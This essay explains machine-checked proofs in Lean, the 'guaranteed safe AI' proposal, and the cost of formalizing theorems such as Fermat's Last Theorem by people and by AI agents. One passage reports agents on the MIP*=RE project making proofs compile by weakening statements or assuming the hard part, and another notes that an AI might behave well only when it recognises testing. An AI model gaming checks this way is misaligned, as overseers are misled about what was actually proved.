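# What large mathematical formalization projects show about the cost of proving AI systems safe

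## What a machine-checked proof is, and what people hope to prove about AI

A machine-checked proof is written in enough detail for a computer program to check every step against the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians use these proofs to settle doubts about arguments too long for a referee to check, and engineers use them to rule out faults in software and hardware. Some AI safety researchers propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide machine-checked proofs that their systems will not do certain harmful things.

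Nobody has yet proved a frontier AI system safe, so there is no record of how much work it takes. There is a record from mathematics, where teams have spent decades putting known theorems into a form that a computer can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Whether proofs about AI could speed up similarly depends on which parts of the work became faster, and on whether a safety proof consists of the same parts.

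### How a proof assistant works

People in the field call this kind of rewriting *formalization*, and *autoformalization* when an AI system does it. Both take place in a *proof assistant*, a program for writing formal statements and proofs and checking them. Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (until recently Coq) and Lean are examples. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. A complete Lean file can be very short. This one follows an example in a beginner's tutorial by the programmer Dan Abramov:

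```
def age : Nat := 42
def birthYear : Nat := 2025 - age

theorem sum_is_2025 : age + birthYear = 2025 := by
  rfl
```

The first two lines each define a name for a specific whole number (`Nat` is Lean's name for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on). The line that begins with `theorem` gives the claim's name and, after the colon, the claim that the two numbers add up to 2025. Everything after the last `:=` is the proof, which here is the single instruction `rfl`, short for "reflexivity". It makes Lean compute both sides and confirm that the results are the same.

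Here, *statement* means the formal sentence that a proof establishes, together with the definitions it uses. The definitions are included because the line about 2025 has no meaning without those of `age` and `birthYear`. In serious mathematics the definitions go many layers deep, and people take most of them from a library. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which volunteers build and review. Hales reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor considers the library the main reason to use Lean (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026).

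The part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof is valid is its *kernel*. Lean's kernel checks proofs in the same way that programming languages check types. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. As Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains, checking a proof then means checking that it has the right type. For example, a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" is therefore a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves.

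People rarely write these expressions by hand. Instead, they and AI systems write short instructions called tactics, such as `rfl`, which generate the full expression. The kernel then checks the expression the same way regardless of what produced it. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the system's soundness, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. An AI system can likewise search for proofs by any method, however unreliable, because a wrong proof fails the check. People have to trust only the kernel, which Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes as a small component around which the rest of Lean is built. Even so, he and other Lean developers advise users to run important proofs through several checkers written by different people.

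An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three of them. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows a choice of an element from any collection that has at least one. The third is used to group related things together, as when one treats 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number, and it makes the related things equal in the new collection. Users can also add their own axioms, but *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. In an example from the textbook, someone declares a contradiction as an axiom and proves 1 = 0 from it in one line. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because 1 = 0 does follow from a contradiction. To catch such axioms, users can run a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through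 other theorems.

That command also exposes unfinished work. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which can stand in for a proof of any statement. Authors use it to build a long proof from the top down. They write the main argument, put `sorry` wherever a smaller result still needs a proof, check that the parts fit together, and then replace the placeholders one by one. Lean implements `sorry` with an axiom named `sorryAx`. A theorem may look finished in the editor while an earlier result it uses still contains a `sorry`, but `sorryAx` will appear in the theorem's list of axioms.

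### What the kernel does not check

Suppose the file above is about a real person, Alice, who is actually 43. The theorem is still true and the proof is still valid, because the kernel has established only that 42 and 1983 add up to 2025. The error is in the first definition, and nothing inside Lean could reveal it. More generally, according to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended.

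A successful check also does not show that a theorem is worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

A much larger example shows how people and software share the work of checking a proof. On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on four grounds: the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Software could settle the last three. The first needed human judgement, which took so little time only because the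 statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully reviewed it.

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for the checked proof to mean what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, it includes the checkers and a few definitions from Mathlib, and for the file about Alice, it includes her age. A proof about a machine would add a description of the hardware, and a proof about what a machine does to people would add one of those people and their surroundings.

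### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for proving AI systems safe. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might even recognise that it is being tested and behave well because of it. The paper proposes that, above some level of risk, developers should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three components.

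The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A specification is a statement of what a program or system must or must not do. For a self-driving car, it might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. For a chatbot, it might be that the system never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this is far harder to write down, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. They rank possible specifications from none, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context.

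The *world model* is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings. It has to predict what would happen after a given output of the system. It only needs to cover what bears on the specification, and where it is inexact it should err on the side of caution. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For messier settings, one suggestion is that AI could learn or write the model and human experts could audit it. People are the hardest thing to model. One proposal is for the model to list a range of things a person might do, and for the proof to hold for every one of them, so that nobody has to predict which one the person will choose.

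The *verifier* supplies evidence that the AI system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. At best, this evidence is a formal proof. Without a proof, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people would need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and not the AI system or even the proof.

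In a proof assistant's terms, the safety specification is the statement to prove, and the world model supplies many of the definitions and assumptions it uses. The verifier covers both the search for a proof and the kernel's check. A safety proof holds only "relative to the world model", much as the result about Alice depended on the definition of `age`. The paper gives a simple calculation of how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the system safe over n steps within the model. The system should then stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps and about 37 per cent over a million.

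The 2024 paper also acknowledged that strong guarantees imposed a very high burden, even for fairly simple properties of software, because the proofs took highly specialised labour. The hope was that AI would take over much of this work, and the paper sketched how one might train a system to translate the mathematical literature into formal language and prove what it had translated. Two years later Hales called such translation, known as autoformalization, "a practical reality". The scarcity of proof-writing labour is now a weaker objection than it was, though other researchers still dispute that guaranteed safety can reach as far as its proponents want.

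### Three kinds of claim about an AI system

What a proof about AI would involve depends heavily on its subject. A claim can concern the *software around a model*, such as the code that checks passwords, restricts which files the model may open, or runs the programs the model writes. Such code consists of exact instructions, which a proof assistant can represent directly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that provably admit nobody without the right credentials, and AI that translates programs from the language C into Rust with a proof that the old and new versions do the same thing. Many proofs about ordinary software already exist. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

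A claim can also concern the *outputs of a trained network*. A neural network is a function f that turns an input into an output by arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers. A claim about it has the form "for every input x in some set A, the output f(x) lies in some permitted set B." For example, one might want to prove that changing a photograph by less than a certain amount never alters the label an image classifier gives it. Such a claim involves only numbers that the developer already has, so the proof needs no world model.

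Most fears about advanced AI concern its effects in the world rather than its code or outputs as such. Whether a piece of advice injures someone depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and the network doesn't contain those facts. Dalrymple and colleagues write that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, not relations between inputs and outcomes.

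### Why mathematics is the evidence, and where the cost falls

Formal proofs in mathematics can be a guide to proving properties of AI systems. According to Lean's textbook, there is no sharp line between verifying mathematics and verifying a system, because once someone has described the system in mathematical terms, proving it correct is theorem proving like any other. Mathematics also offers the largest formal proofs for which anyone has recorded the effort. Its definitions, such as that of a prime number, are settled, whereas "harm" has no agreed definition, formal or otherwise.

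So mathematics shows how much work proofs take under favourable conditions. Tasks that are laborious even there will probably be laborious in proofs about AI too. Other tasks, such as agreeing on definitions, may be easy in mathematics only because mathematicians did the work generations ago. But mathematics is not easier in every respect, since famous theorems need long chains of difficult ideas and many useful facts about software need none. A single ratio between the effort needed in the two fields would therefore mean little, and it is better to examine each kind of work separately.

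The work of producing a machine-checked proof has six parts: stating the claim, building whatever the library lacks, planning the proof and dividing up the tasks, writing the proof, checking it, and keeping it valid afterwards. Published totals tend to combine these parts or leave some out. For example, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds on Mathlib, so the work on that proof does not include the years spent building the library.

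Stating the claim means writing the statement and checking that it means what its writers intend. This can take a lot of work before any proving starts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. It is that long because its writers had to supply definitions that no existing library contains. Proofs run into such *library gaps* too, and need missing theorems as well as definitions. According to Lean's introduction to Mathlib, building formal proofs from scratch is impractical.

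The choice of proof matters because most theorems have more than one, and the one that reads best on paper may not be the easiest to formalize. Large projects usually begin with a *blueprint*, a detailed plan in ordinary language that breaks the proof into small results and shows which depends on which. Some also set *milestones*, intermediate statements that people review in advance so that the work of proving them and the work that relies on them can proceed separately. The prime number theorem describes how primes become less common among larger numbers, and Kontorovich designed a blueprint for it whose pieces volunteers could take on in a few spare hours at the weekend. According to the Simons Foundation, participants at a workshop in New York in June 2025 finished the remaining pieces in five eight-hour days.

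Writing the proof means turning that plan into code that the kernel accepts, and it is the part that autoformalization most obviously replaces. Checking takes computing power for the proof and human attention for the statement. The code also needs upkeep because Lean and Mathlib keep changing, which is easy to forget since a theorem once proved stays proved. Mathlib's maintainers run automatic tests to check that each new contribution works with everything already there. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly run rush to formalize everything would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage. Proofs about AI systems need further upkeep because a proof about a network holds for one particular set of learned numbers. When the developer retrains the network, the old proof describes a version that is no longer in use.

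## What writing the proofs cost when people did it

Before AI systems could write long formal proofs, mathematicians and computer scientists wrote them by hand, and the largest took years. The teams that formalized the odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture published enough detail to show how they spent their time. A third project, on Fermat's Last Theorem, was still under way when Anthropic's AI formalized the whole theorem. In all three, people spent much of their time designing definitions, building libraries and reworking the mathematics, rather than writing proofs line by line.

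### The odd order theorem

A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the eight rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same form a group. The odd order theorem is that every group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means roughly that one can break it down in stages into pieces where a combined with b always equals b combined with a. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved this in 1963, in 255 pages that filled an entire issue of a journal.

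Georges Gonthier, who had already formalized the four-colour theorem, led a team of 15 at a joint centre of Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria. They worked in Rocq from May 2006 to September 2012, according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015). Group theorists had simplified the argument since the 1963 paper and published the improved version in two systematic books, so the team could start from those. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) reports that the team followed the books with few exceptions and had to correct or rephrase only a few arguments.

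The two books total about 250 pages, which became about 40,000 lines of Rocq. The whole development has over 150,000 lines, 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. Almost 80 per cent of it is background theory, such as linear algebra and Galois theory. Getting these libraries right took more time than any other part of the project, and the team regularly stopped to consolidate what they had just written.

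Writing formal proofs took so much work partly because people building a formal library have to settle questions that a textbook leaves to the reader. For example, the "direct product" of two subgroups makes sense only under certain conditions, one of which is that they share no element except the identity. Mathematicians working on paper don't form the product when the conditions fail, but a function in Rocq has to return something for every input. The team therefore made the product return the empty set, which is not a group, in the invalid cases. This made products simpler to write down, but anyone who later used a theorem about them often had to prove that the conditions held. Once thousands of theorems depended on such a choice, a poor one would have taken a lot of work to reverse.

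The team also replaced work that was already correct. They constructed the algebraic numbers (the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients), then rebuilt them more directly. They formalized a two-page combinatorial argument by hand, and later wrote a search procedure inside Rocq that proves the same result in fewer lines and compiles twice as fast. The final line count leaves out the work they replaced.

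### Flyspeck

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years before giving up, exhausted, and the full proof appeared only in 2006, without their complete certification. In January 2003, Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a proof that a computer could check throughout. Flyspeck's collaborators completed that proof in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code (Hales 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*).

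Twenty work-years over eleven calendar years is an average of fewer than two people working full time. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the project's official account, lists 22 authors, but they did not all work on the project throughout. Major work on the text of the proof began only in 2008, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. A conference in Hanoi the following year turned the project into a large collaboration, with main groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. The eleven years therefore reflect funding and staffing more than how quickly people can write formal proofs.

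Unlike Gonthier's team, Hales also had no polished account of the proof to work from. As he revised the 1998 text to make it precise enough to formalize, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the trouble came from dividing the space around the balls into cells, a step that reduces a claim about infinitely many balls to a claim about one ball and its neighbours. The original cells were very complicated to describe exactly. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced cells with simpler rules. They needed more computer calculation but much less text, and Hales rebuilt the proof using them.

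The result was a book-length blueprint, *Dense Sphere Packings*. Hales and colleagues explain that it uses only a few major concepts, because each new one needs its own library of supporting results. It also keeps the chapters as independent as possible, so that people could work on them separately, and has computers do many calculations that the original proof did by hand. The collaborators revised the book and the formal proof together, correcting hundreds of small errors. Hales recalls asking himself each week whether it would help more to revise the mathematics or to formalize what was there, and he chose to revise until shortly before the end.

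The time people spent writing formal proofs went largely to looking for theorems, because in HOL Light, the main proof assistant for Flyspeck, users nearly always have to cite an earlier theorem by its exact name. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. The collaborators also had to keep the book and the code consistent, and to reconcile three list libraries that differed slightly.

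The proof also needs nearly a thousand inequalities about functions of up to six variables, each of which has to hold at every point of some region. The collaborators proved them with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For the function x − arctan(x) with x between 1 and 2, the simplest form of interval arithmetic shows only that the value lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out a negative value. A better method uses the function's value and slope at the midpoint, together with a bound on how much it curves. This gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, which proves the function is positive. If the range is still too wide to settle an inequality, the program divides the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each one.

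Checking the inequalities is slow inside a proof assistant, because HOL Light derives the result of every operation as a theorem instead of relying on the processor's decimal arithmetic. Hales spent months reworking the inequalities until an ordinary program could check them in about 10 hours. The formal check took about 5,000 processor-hours, and was feasible only because Alexey Solovyev optimized it heavily, for instance by building large multiplication tables so that HOL Light could look up products. It ran in less than a week on 32 processor cores in Microsoft's cloud. Solovyev's time was the scarce resource; he wrote his doctoral thesis on these calculations.

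Another calculation lists every arrangement of neighbouring balls that might contradict the conjecture. This part of Flyspeck comes closest to proving something about existing software, because the team had to prove the correctness of a program that Hales had written years earlier with no thought of verification. The program stored the same information in several places, so the formal proof needed extra results showing that the copies always agreed. Hales describes checking a translation of a translation of a translation of his old Java code as "a very unpleasant experience", and calls it a cardinal rule never to verify code that was not written with verification in mind.

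The collaborators did not manage to put the whole proof in one system. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) gives the ultimate aim as a complete proof in a single proof assistant, although the work was then spread over HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq. Solovyev later did the inequalities in HOL Light instead of Rocq, but the list of arrangements stayed in Isabelle. The main proof in HOL Light assumes the Isabelle result, which someone had to translate by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

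### Fermat's Last Theorem before AI

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s. The papers that completed the proof total about 150 pages but rely on a large body of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026) that a full proof takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

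When Buzzard applied for funding in 2023, a typical formalization covered at most a few hundred pages, so he proposed to *reduce* Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s rather than formalize the whole proof. This means proving in Lean that the theorem is true if those results are. The work is roughly like formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor but not the work they cite, though Buzzard chose a more modern version of the argument. A British research council has funded the project since 2024.

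Even this smaller task started slowly. Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators on one space of automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that play a key part in the proof. They defined the space and proved that it is finite-dimensional, meaning that one can build every form in it from a fixed finite list of forms. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so Buzzard could have assumed it, but he wanted the central objects of the proof to be in Mathlib, where other people could use them. In April 2026 he was still confident of completing the reduction by 2029, but could not see a way to formalize the whole theorem by then.

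Five months later, Anthropic's AI had done it. Buzzard explained in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the AI had followed a 1995 account of the original proof instead of his modern route. He had based his forecast mainly on how long people needed to write difficult definitions, which in April he thought AI could not write.

Buzzard also points out that the teams behind the older projects chose theorems that looked impressive but were within reach of the available tools. The odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture have long proofs, but those proofs are about finite groups, spheres and graphs, which are simple to define. Later teams took on more abstract objects, as in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which about 15 people completed in Lean in 2022. Still, experts picked the problems behind the famous successes because they expected to succeed. This limits how far one can generalize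 from those projects, since a developer who has to prove a particular system safe cannot pick an easier system.

### Lines, pages and work-years

Ideally, an estimate of the work needed for a new formalization would start from the length of the ordinary proof. The usual conversion rate is the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of the formal text divided by the length of the informal text. The two books on the odd order theorem have about 250 pages, or 9,000 lines if a page holds about 36. The Rocq proof of the same material has about 40,000 lines, so the factor is about 4.4. This agrees with Gonthier and colleagues, who report four to five formal lines for each line of the books.

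That figure leaves out the libraries, which were most of the work. It also depends heavily on who wrote the formal text and in what language. In 2026 a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize the odd order theorem again, in Lean and from the same two books. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, compare the two versions and find about fifteen times as many lines in theirs. Dividing each count by the same 9,000 lines gives very different factors:

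| Formal text counted | Lines | Lines per line of the books |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, the proof itself | about 40,000 | 4.4 |
| Rocq, with its libraries | about 150,000 | 17 |
| Lean, without Mathlib | 626,021 | 70 |

The factor did not predict effort. The team finished the Lean version, along with several further theorems, in about seven months, although the factor implied that it would take far longer than the Rocq version. Nie and colleagues themselves warn against treating line counts as a measure of labour.

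Page counts don't reliably predict the length of a formal proof, even within one project. Two sections of the books each have eight pages, but one became 4,009 lines of Lean and the other 73,314. An author can assume a lot of knowledge in one page, and a formal proof has to spell out whatever the library does not already supply. Rewriting the informal proof can also change the factor. When Hales moved much of the Kepler proof from text into calculation, he shortened the informal text, which by itself would raise the factor even though he aimed to make formalization easier.

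Another possible measure is lines per work-year. Flyspeck's 500,000 lines took 20 work-years, which is 25,000 lines per work-year, or about 100 per working day. At $100,000 per work-year, the project would have cost $2 million, or $4 a line. The only figure for the odd order theorem is an outside guess. *A Formalization of Finite Group Theory* (2022), which describes a similar but smaller project, suggests that about ninety work-years would be unsurprising. That equals fifteen authors times six years, so it's probably too high unless all of them worked full time throughout. If it were right, the rate would be about 1,700 lines per work-year, a fifteenth of Flyspeck's.

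Hales and colleagues considered the two projects roughly similar in size and complexity, and put two verified pieces of software, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, in the same class. The difference in line counts does not mean that the Flyspeck team was fifteen times as productive. Gonthier's team wrote in a proof language designed to be concise, whereas Hales had shortcuts that generated long stretches of code from a few keystrokes. The counts also treat libraries differently, since Gonthier's includes the libraries his team built, while much of the geometry and analysis that Flyspeck needed went into HOL Light's standard library.

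Nie and colleagues compared the two odd order proofs section by section and found no stable ratio between the line counts in Lean and Rocq. One section took 174 lines in Lean and 1,154 in Rocq, while another took 42,717 in Lean and 1,225 in Rocq. Flyspeck's rate of 25,000 lines per work-year therefore can't be used to estimate the work a proof would take in another system. Flyspeck's total of 20 work-years is a better measure of the project's effort, since it presumably includes the many weeks when Hales improved the mathematics and wrote no formal proof.

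## What writing the proofs costs when AI does it

When an AI system writes a formal proof, the main expense is computing rather than salaries. AI companies charge by the *token*, a unit of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost several times more than input tokens, which it reads. Anthropic has published the length of its Fermat run, the size of the proof and the number of output tokens, but not the price. A rough estimate is still possible, and smaller projects provide some of the missing information.

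### The Fermat run

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude could make progress on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed. Claude worked as a team of agents, copies of the model that each take on their own tasks, and the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work then moved to Prove2Me, a platform for shared formal proofs built by Peng's group at Columbia University, where dozens of agents finished the proof in one run, from the early hours of August 7, 2026 to 10 p.m. on August 17.

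Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth, and about 30,300 by the end. The final proof uses 29,511 of them, and their proofs contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The final proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. That is over five times the size of Mathlib.

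People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Otherwise they encouraged the agents and occasionally commented on priorities, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents drew on a lot of earlier human work. They built on Mathlib, adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an older project on a special case of the theorem, and followed a published account of the proof.

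The line count makes the proof look larger than it is. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, and when Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the result, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Some of the work from failed attempts was still useful. It supplied about 7 per cent of the non-boilerplate lines, or over 700,000, which is more than the whole of Flyspeck.

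### What six billion tokens cost

The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem and 460 per line. A line of Lean seldom takes more than a few dozen tokens, so most of this text never became part of the proof. Anthropic's excerpts from the agents' reasoning show how they used some of it. One agent found what it called a beautiful route to a lemma, checked that it worked, and dropped it because it depended on a theory that nobody had formalized. Agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case in words, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating the same case.

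Anthropic describes the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which cost customers $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At that price, six billion tokens would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem and 2.3 cents per line.

The full cost was probably much higher, because an agent reads far more than it writes. At each step, the model takes in the relevant files, Lean's error messages and its own earlier work. Anthropic gives no figure for input tokens, but *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.0 billion input tokens and 85.7 million output tokens, a ratio of about 350 to 1. The agents in that project wrote about 680 output tokens per line of finished code, which is not far from the 460 for Fermat.

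About 91 per cent of that input was text that the AI provider had kept in a cache from an earlier step, and providers charge much less for rereading it. If the Fermat run had the same proportions, its cost at the prices of Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, would be as follows:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 billion | $40 | $240,000 |
| New input | 195 billion | $8 | $1,560,000 |
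| Cached input | 1.9 trillion | $0.20 | $380,000 |
| Total | 2.1 trillion | | about $2.2 million |

This is only an illustration, because Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so the Fermat agents may have had much less to read at each step. But it does mean that $300,000 is the price of the output, not an estimate of the project's cost. Neither figure includes the failed attempts, the computers that ran Lean, or the staff who built the platform and supervised the run. Compiling the finished proof in Lean from scratch takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. However, Anthropic presumably pays less for its own computing than it charges customers.

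Using AI was probably cheaper than using people, but the saving could be anything from a factor of two to a factor of several hundred. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that a person needed about a week to formalize one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook (cited in the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). At that rate, the 2,000 to 3,000 pages that Buzzard estimated for a full proof of Fermat would take 40 to 60 work-years, or $4 million to $6 million at the $100,000 per work-year used above for Flyspeck. Research mathematics is much denser than an undergraduate textbook, so the real cost of using people could be many times higher.

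The agents clearly saved time. They needed less than two weeks, while Buzzard's team had planned to spend years on a smaller task.

### Forecasts that failed

The agents kept a shared plan with estimates of how long the remaining parts would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated that the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur about elliptic curves would take "1–3 weeks". At about 3:30 that afternoon, they revised this to "days to ≈a week", and at about 9:40 that evening they finished the proof.

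On the tenth day, an agent took over a step that another agent had estimated would take "weeks" and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written earlier already contained most of the difficult mathematics in another form.

Some estimates were too short for the task as the agents first understood it. On the fourth day, after one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, another noticed that the proposed proof relied on a deep theorem of Kenneth Ribet's. The plan's estimate for that theorem was months. The agents completed the version they needed a week later, in the last minute of the run.

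These examples can't give an average error, because Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, and chose them from notable moments. They do suggest that the forecasts were so poor because the work a step needed depended on what other agents had proved in the meantime, and on whether someone noticed that a seemingly hard problem was really an easier one. The agents may also have been repeating how long such work would take people, since that is what most of the writing they learned from describes.

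Human experts' forecasts were no better than the agents'. Buzzard's April forecast was wrong by years, and Peng's experiment went further than Peng had expected. In early August, neither the agents nor the mathematician who knew the task best could have given a developer a reliable budget for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem.

### A hundred times smaller, ten times longer

The project that Lu and colleagues describe produced about a hundredth as much code as the Fermat run and took ten times as long. It covers part of the proof of MIP* = RE, a theorem about what a referee can learn by questioning two powerful but untrustworthy provers. The provers cannot communicate, but they share quantum entanglement, which lets them coordinate their answers in ways otherwise impossible. According to the theorem, the referee can still use them to confirm any claim that a computer program could eventually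 confirm, such as that another program will stop, however long that takes.

Lu and colleagues formalized the part about a test in which the referee asks both provers for values of a polynomial. This part proves that provers who pass with high probability must behave almost as if they had agreed on one polynomial in advance. An earlier version of the test had a flawed proof, and several results depended on it, so this part was a good candidate for a formal check.

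The work ran for 110 days, from March 7 to June 24, 2026, and agents changed the code on 83 of them. The paper's figure of 63 days covers only completing the proof, not the tidying up afterwards. The project produced 126,367 lines of Lean through 1,790 merged pull requests, which are proposed batches of changes that others review before the project accepts them. AI agents wrote all the code. The human supervisors set the goals, decided what to do where the proof conflicted with the original paper, and checked the final statement and its definitions.

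On April 29, 114 of the 283 results in the blueprint were still not fully formalized, even though only one `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, remained in the code. Agents had got many proofs to compile by assuming the difficult part or weakening the statement. One lemma, for example, called for a set of matrices close to a given quantum measurement. The formal version left out the closeness requirement, and an agent satisfied it with a one-by-one matrix unrelated to the measurement. When the supervisors had agents restore the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten. The agents removed the last one on May 23.

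Much of the effort therefore went into review. Lu and colleagues collected 21,651 review comments and reports, most of them written by AI. About half concerned the mathematics or whether it agreed with the paper. Some of the disagreements were due to errors in the paper. For example, one condition was too weak by a factor of 400, though the main conclusion still held once the condition was corrected.

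The recorded charges came to $10,181.77. They leave out some of the computing, because many of the agents ran on subscriptions or through services that did not log a cost. They also leave out the supervisors' time, which over 110 days could easily have been worth more than the tokens.

Lu and colleagues then used the same system on a second theorem from the proof of MIP* = RE. With newer models, it produced 118,732 lines in 298.5 hours (about 12.5 days) and used 13.7 billion tokens, compared with 30.1 billion for the first project. Better models probably explain part of the reduction, but the agents could also build on the first project's library and started with review procedures that the team had spent months developing.

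### Proofs on a monthly subscription

Some formalization projects don't need a company's computing budget. Anthropic reports that some of its researchers had agents formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem through Prove2Me in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the price of such a subscription at roughly $200 a month. They describe four further projects on the platform, each using one to three subscriptions. The largest formalized *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty, and produced 151,000 lines in 13 days with six agents and $400 of subscriptions. For comparison, they cite another team's formalization of a combinatorics textbook earlier in 2026, which produced 130,000 lines in seven days with 30,000 agents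 and an estimated $100,000 of computing.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | $300,000 (estimate, output only) |
| MIP* = RE, first theorem | 126,367 | 110 days | $10,182 (part of the computing) |
| MIP* = RE, second theorem | 118,732 | 12.4 days | not published |
| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 7 days | $100,000 (computing) |
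| *Bandit Algorithms* | 151,000 | 13 days | $400 (two subscriptions) |
| Vinogradov's theorem | not published | 3 days | $600 (three subscriptions) |

The subscription projects show that a few people with ordinary accounts can now formalize a whole textbook, but we can't conclude that the price of doing so fell 250-fold in a few months. A subscriber pays the same fee however much the agents do within the plan's limits, so the fee may be far below the price of the same tokens bought individually. Chen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of price are not comparable and that the books differ in difficulty. The later projects also used stronger models and a new platform, and nobody has tested the two separately.

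### Navier–Stokes and its missing price

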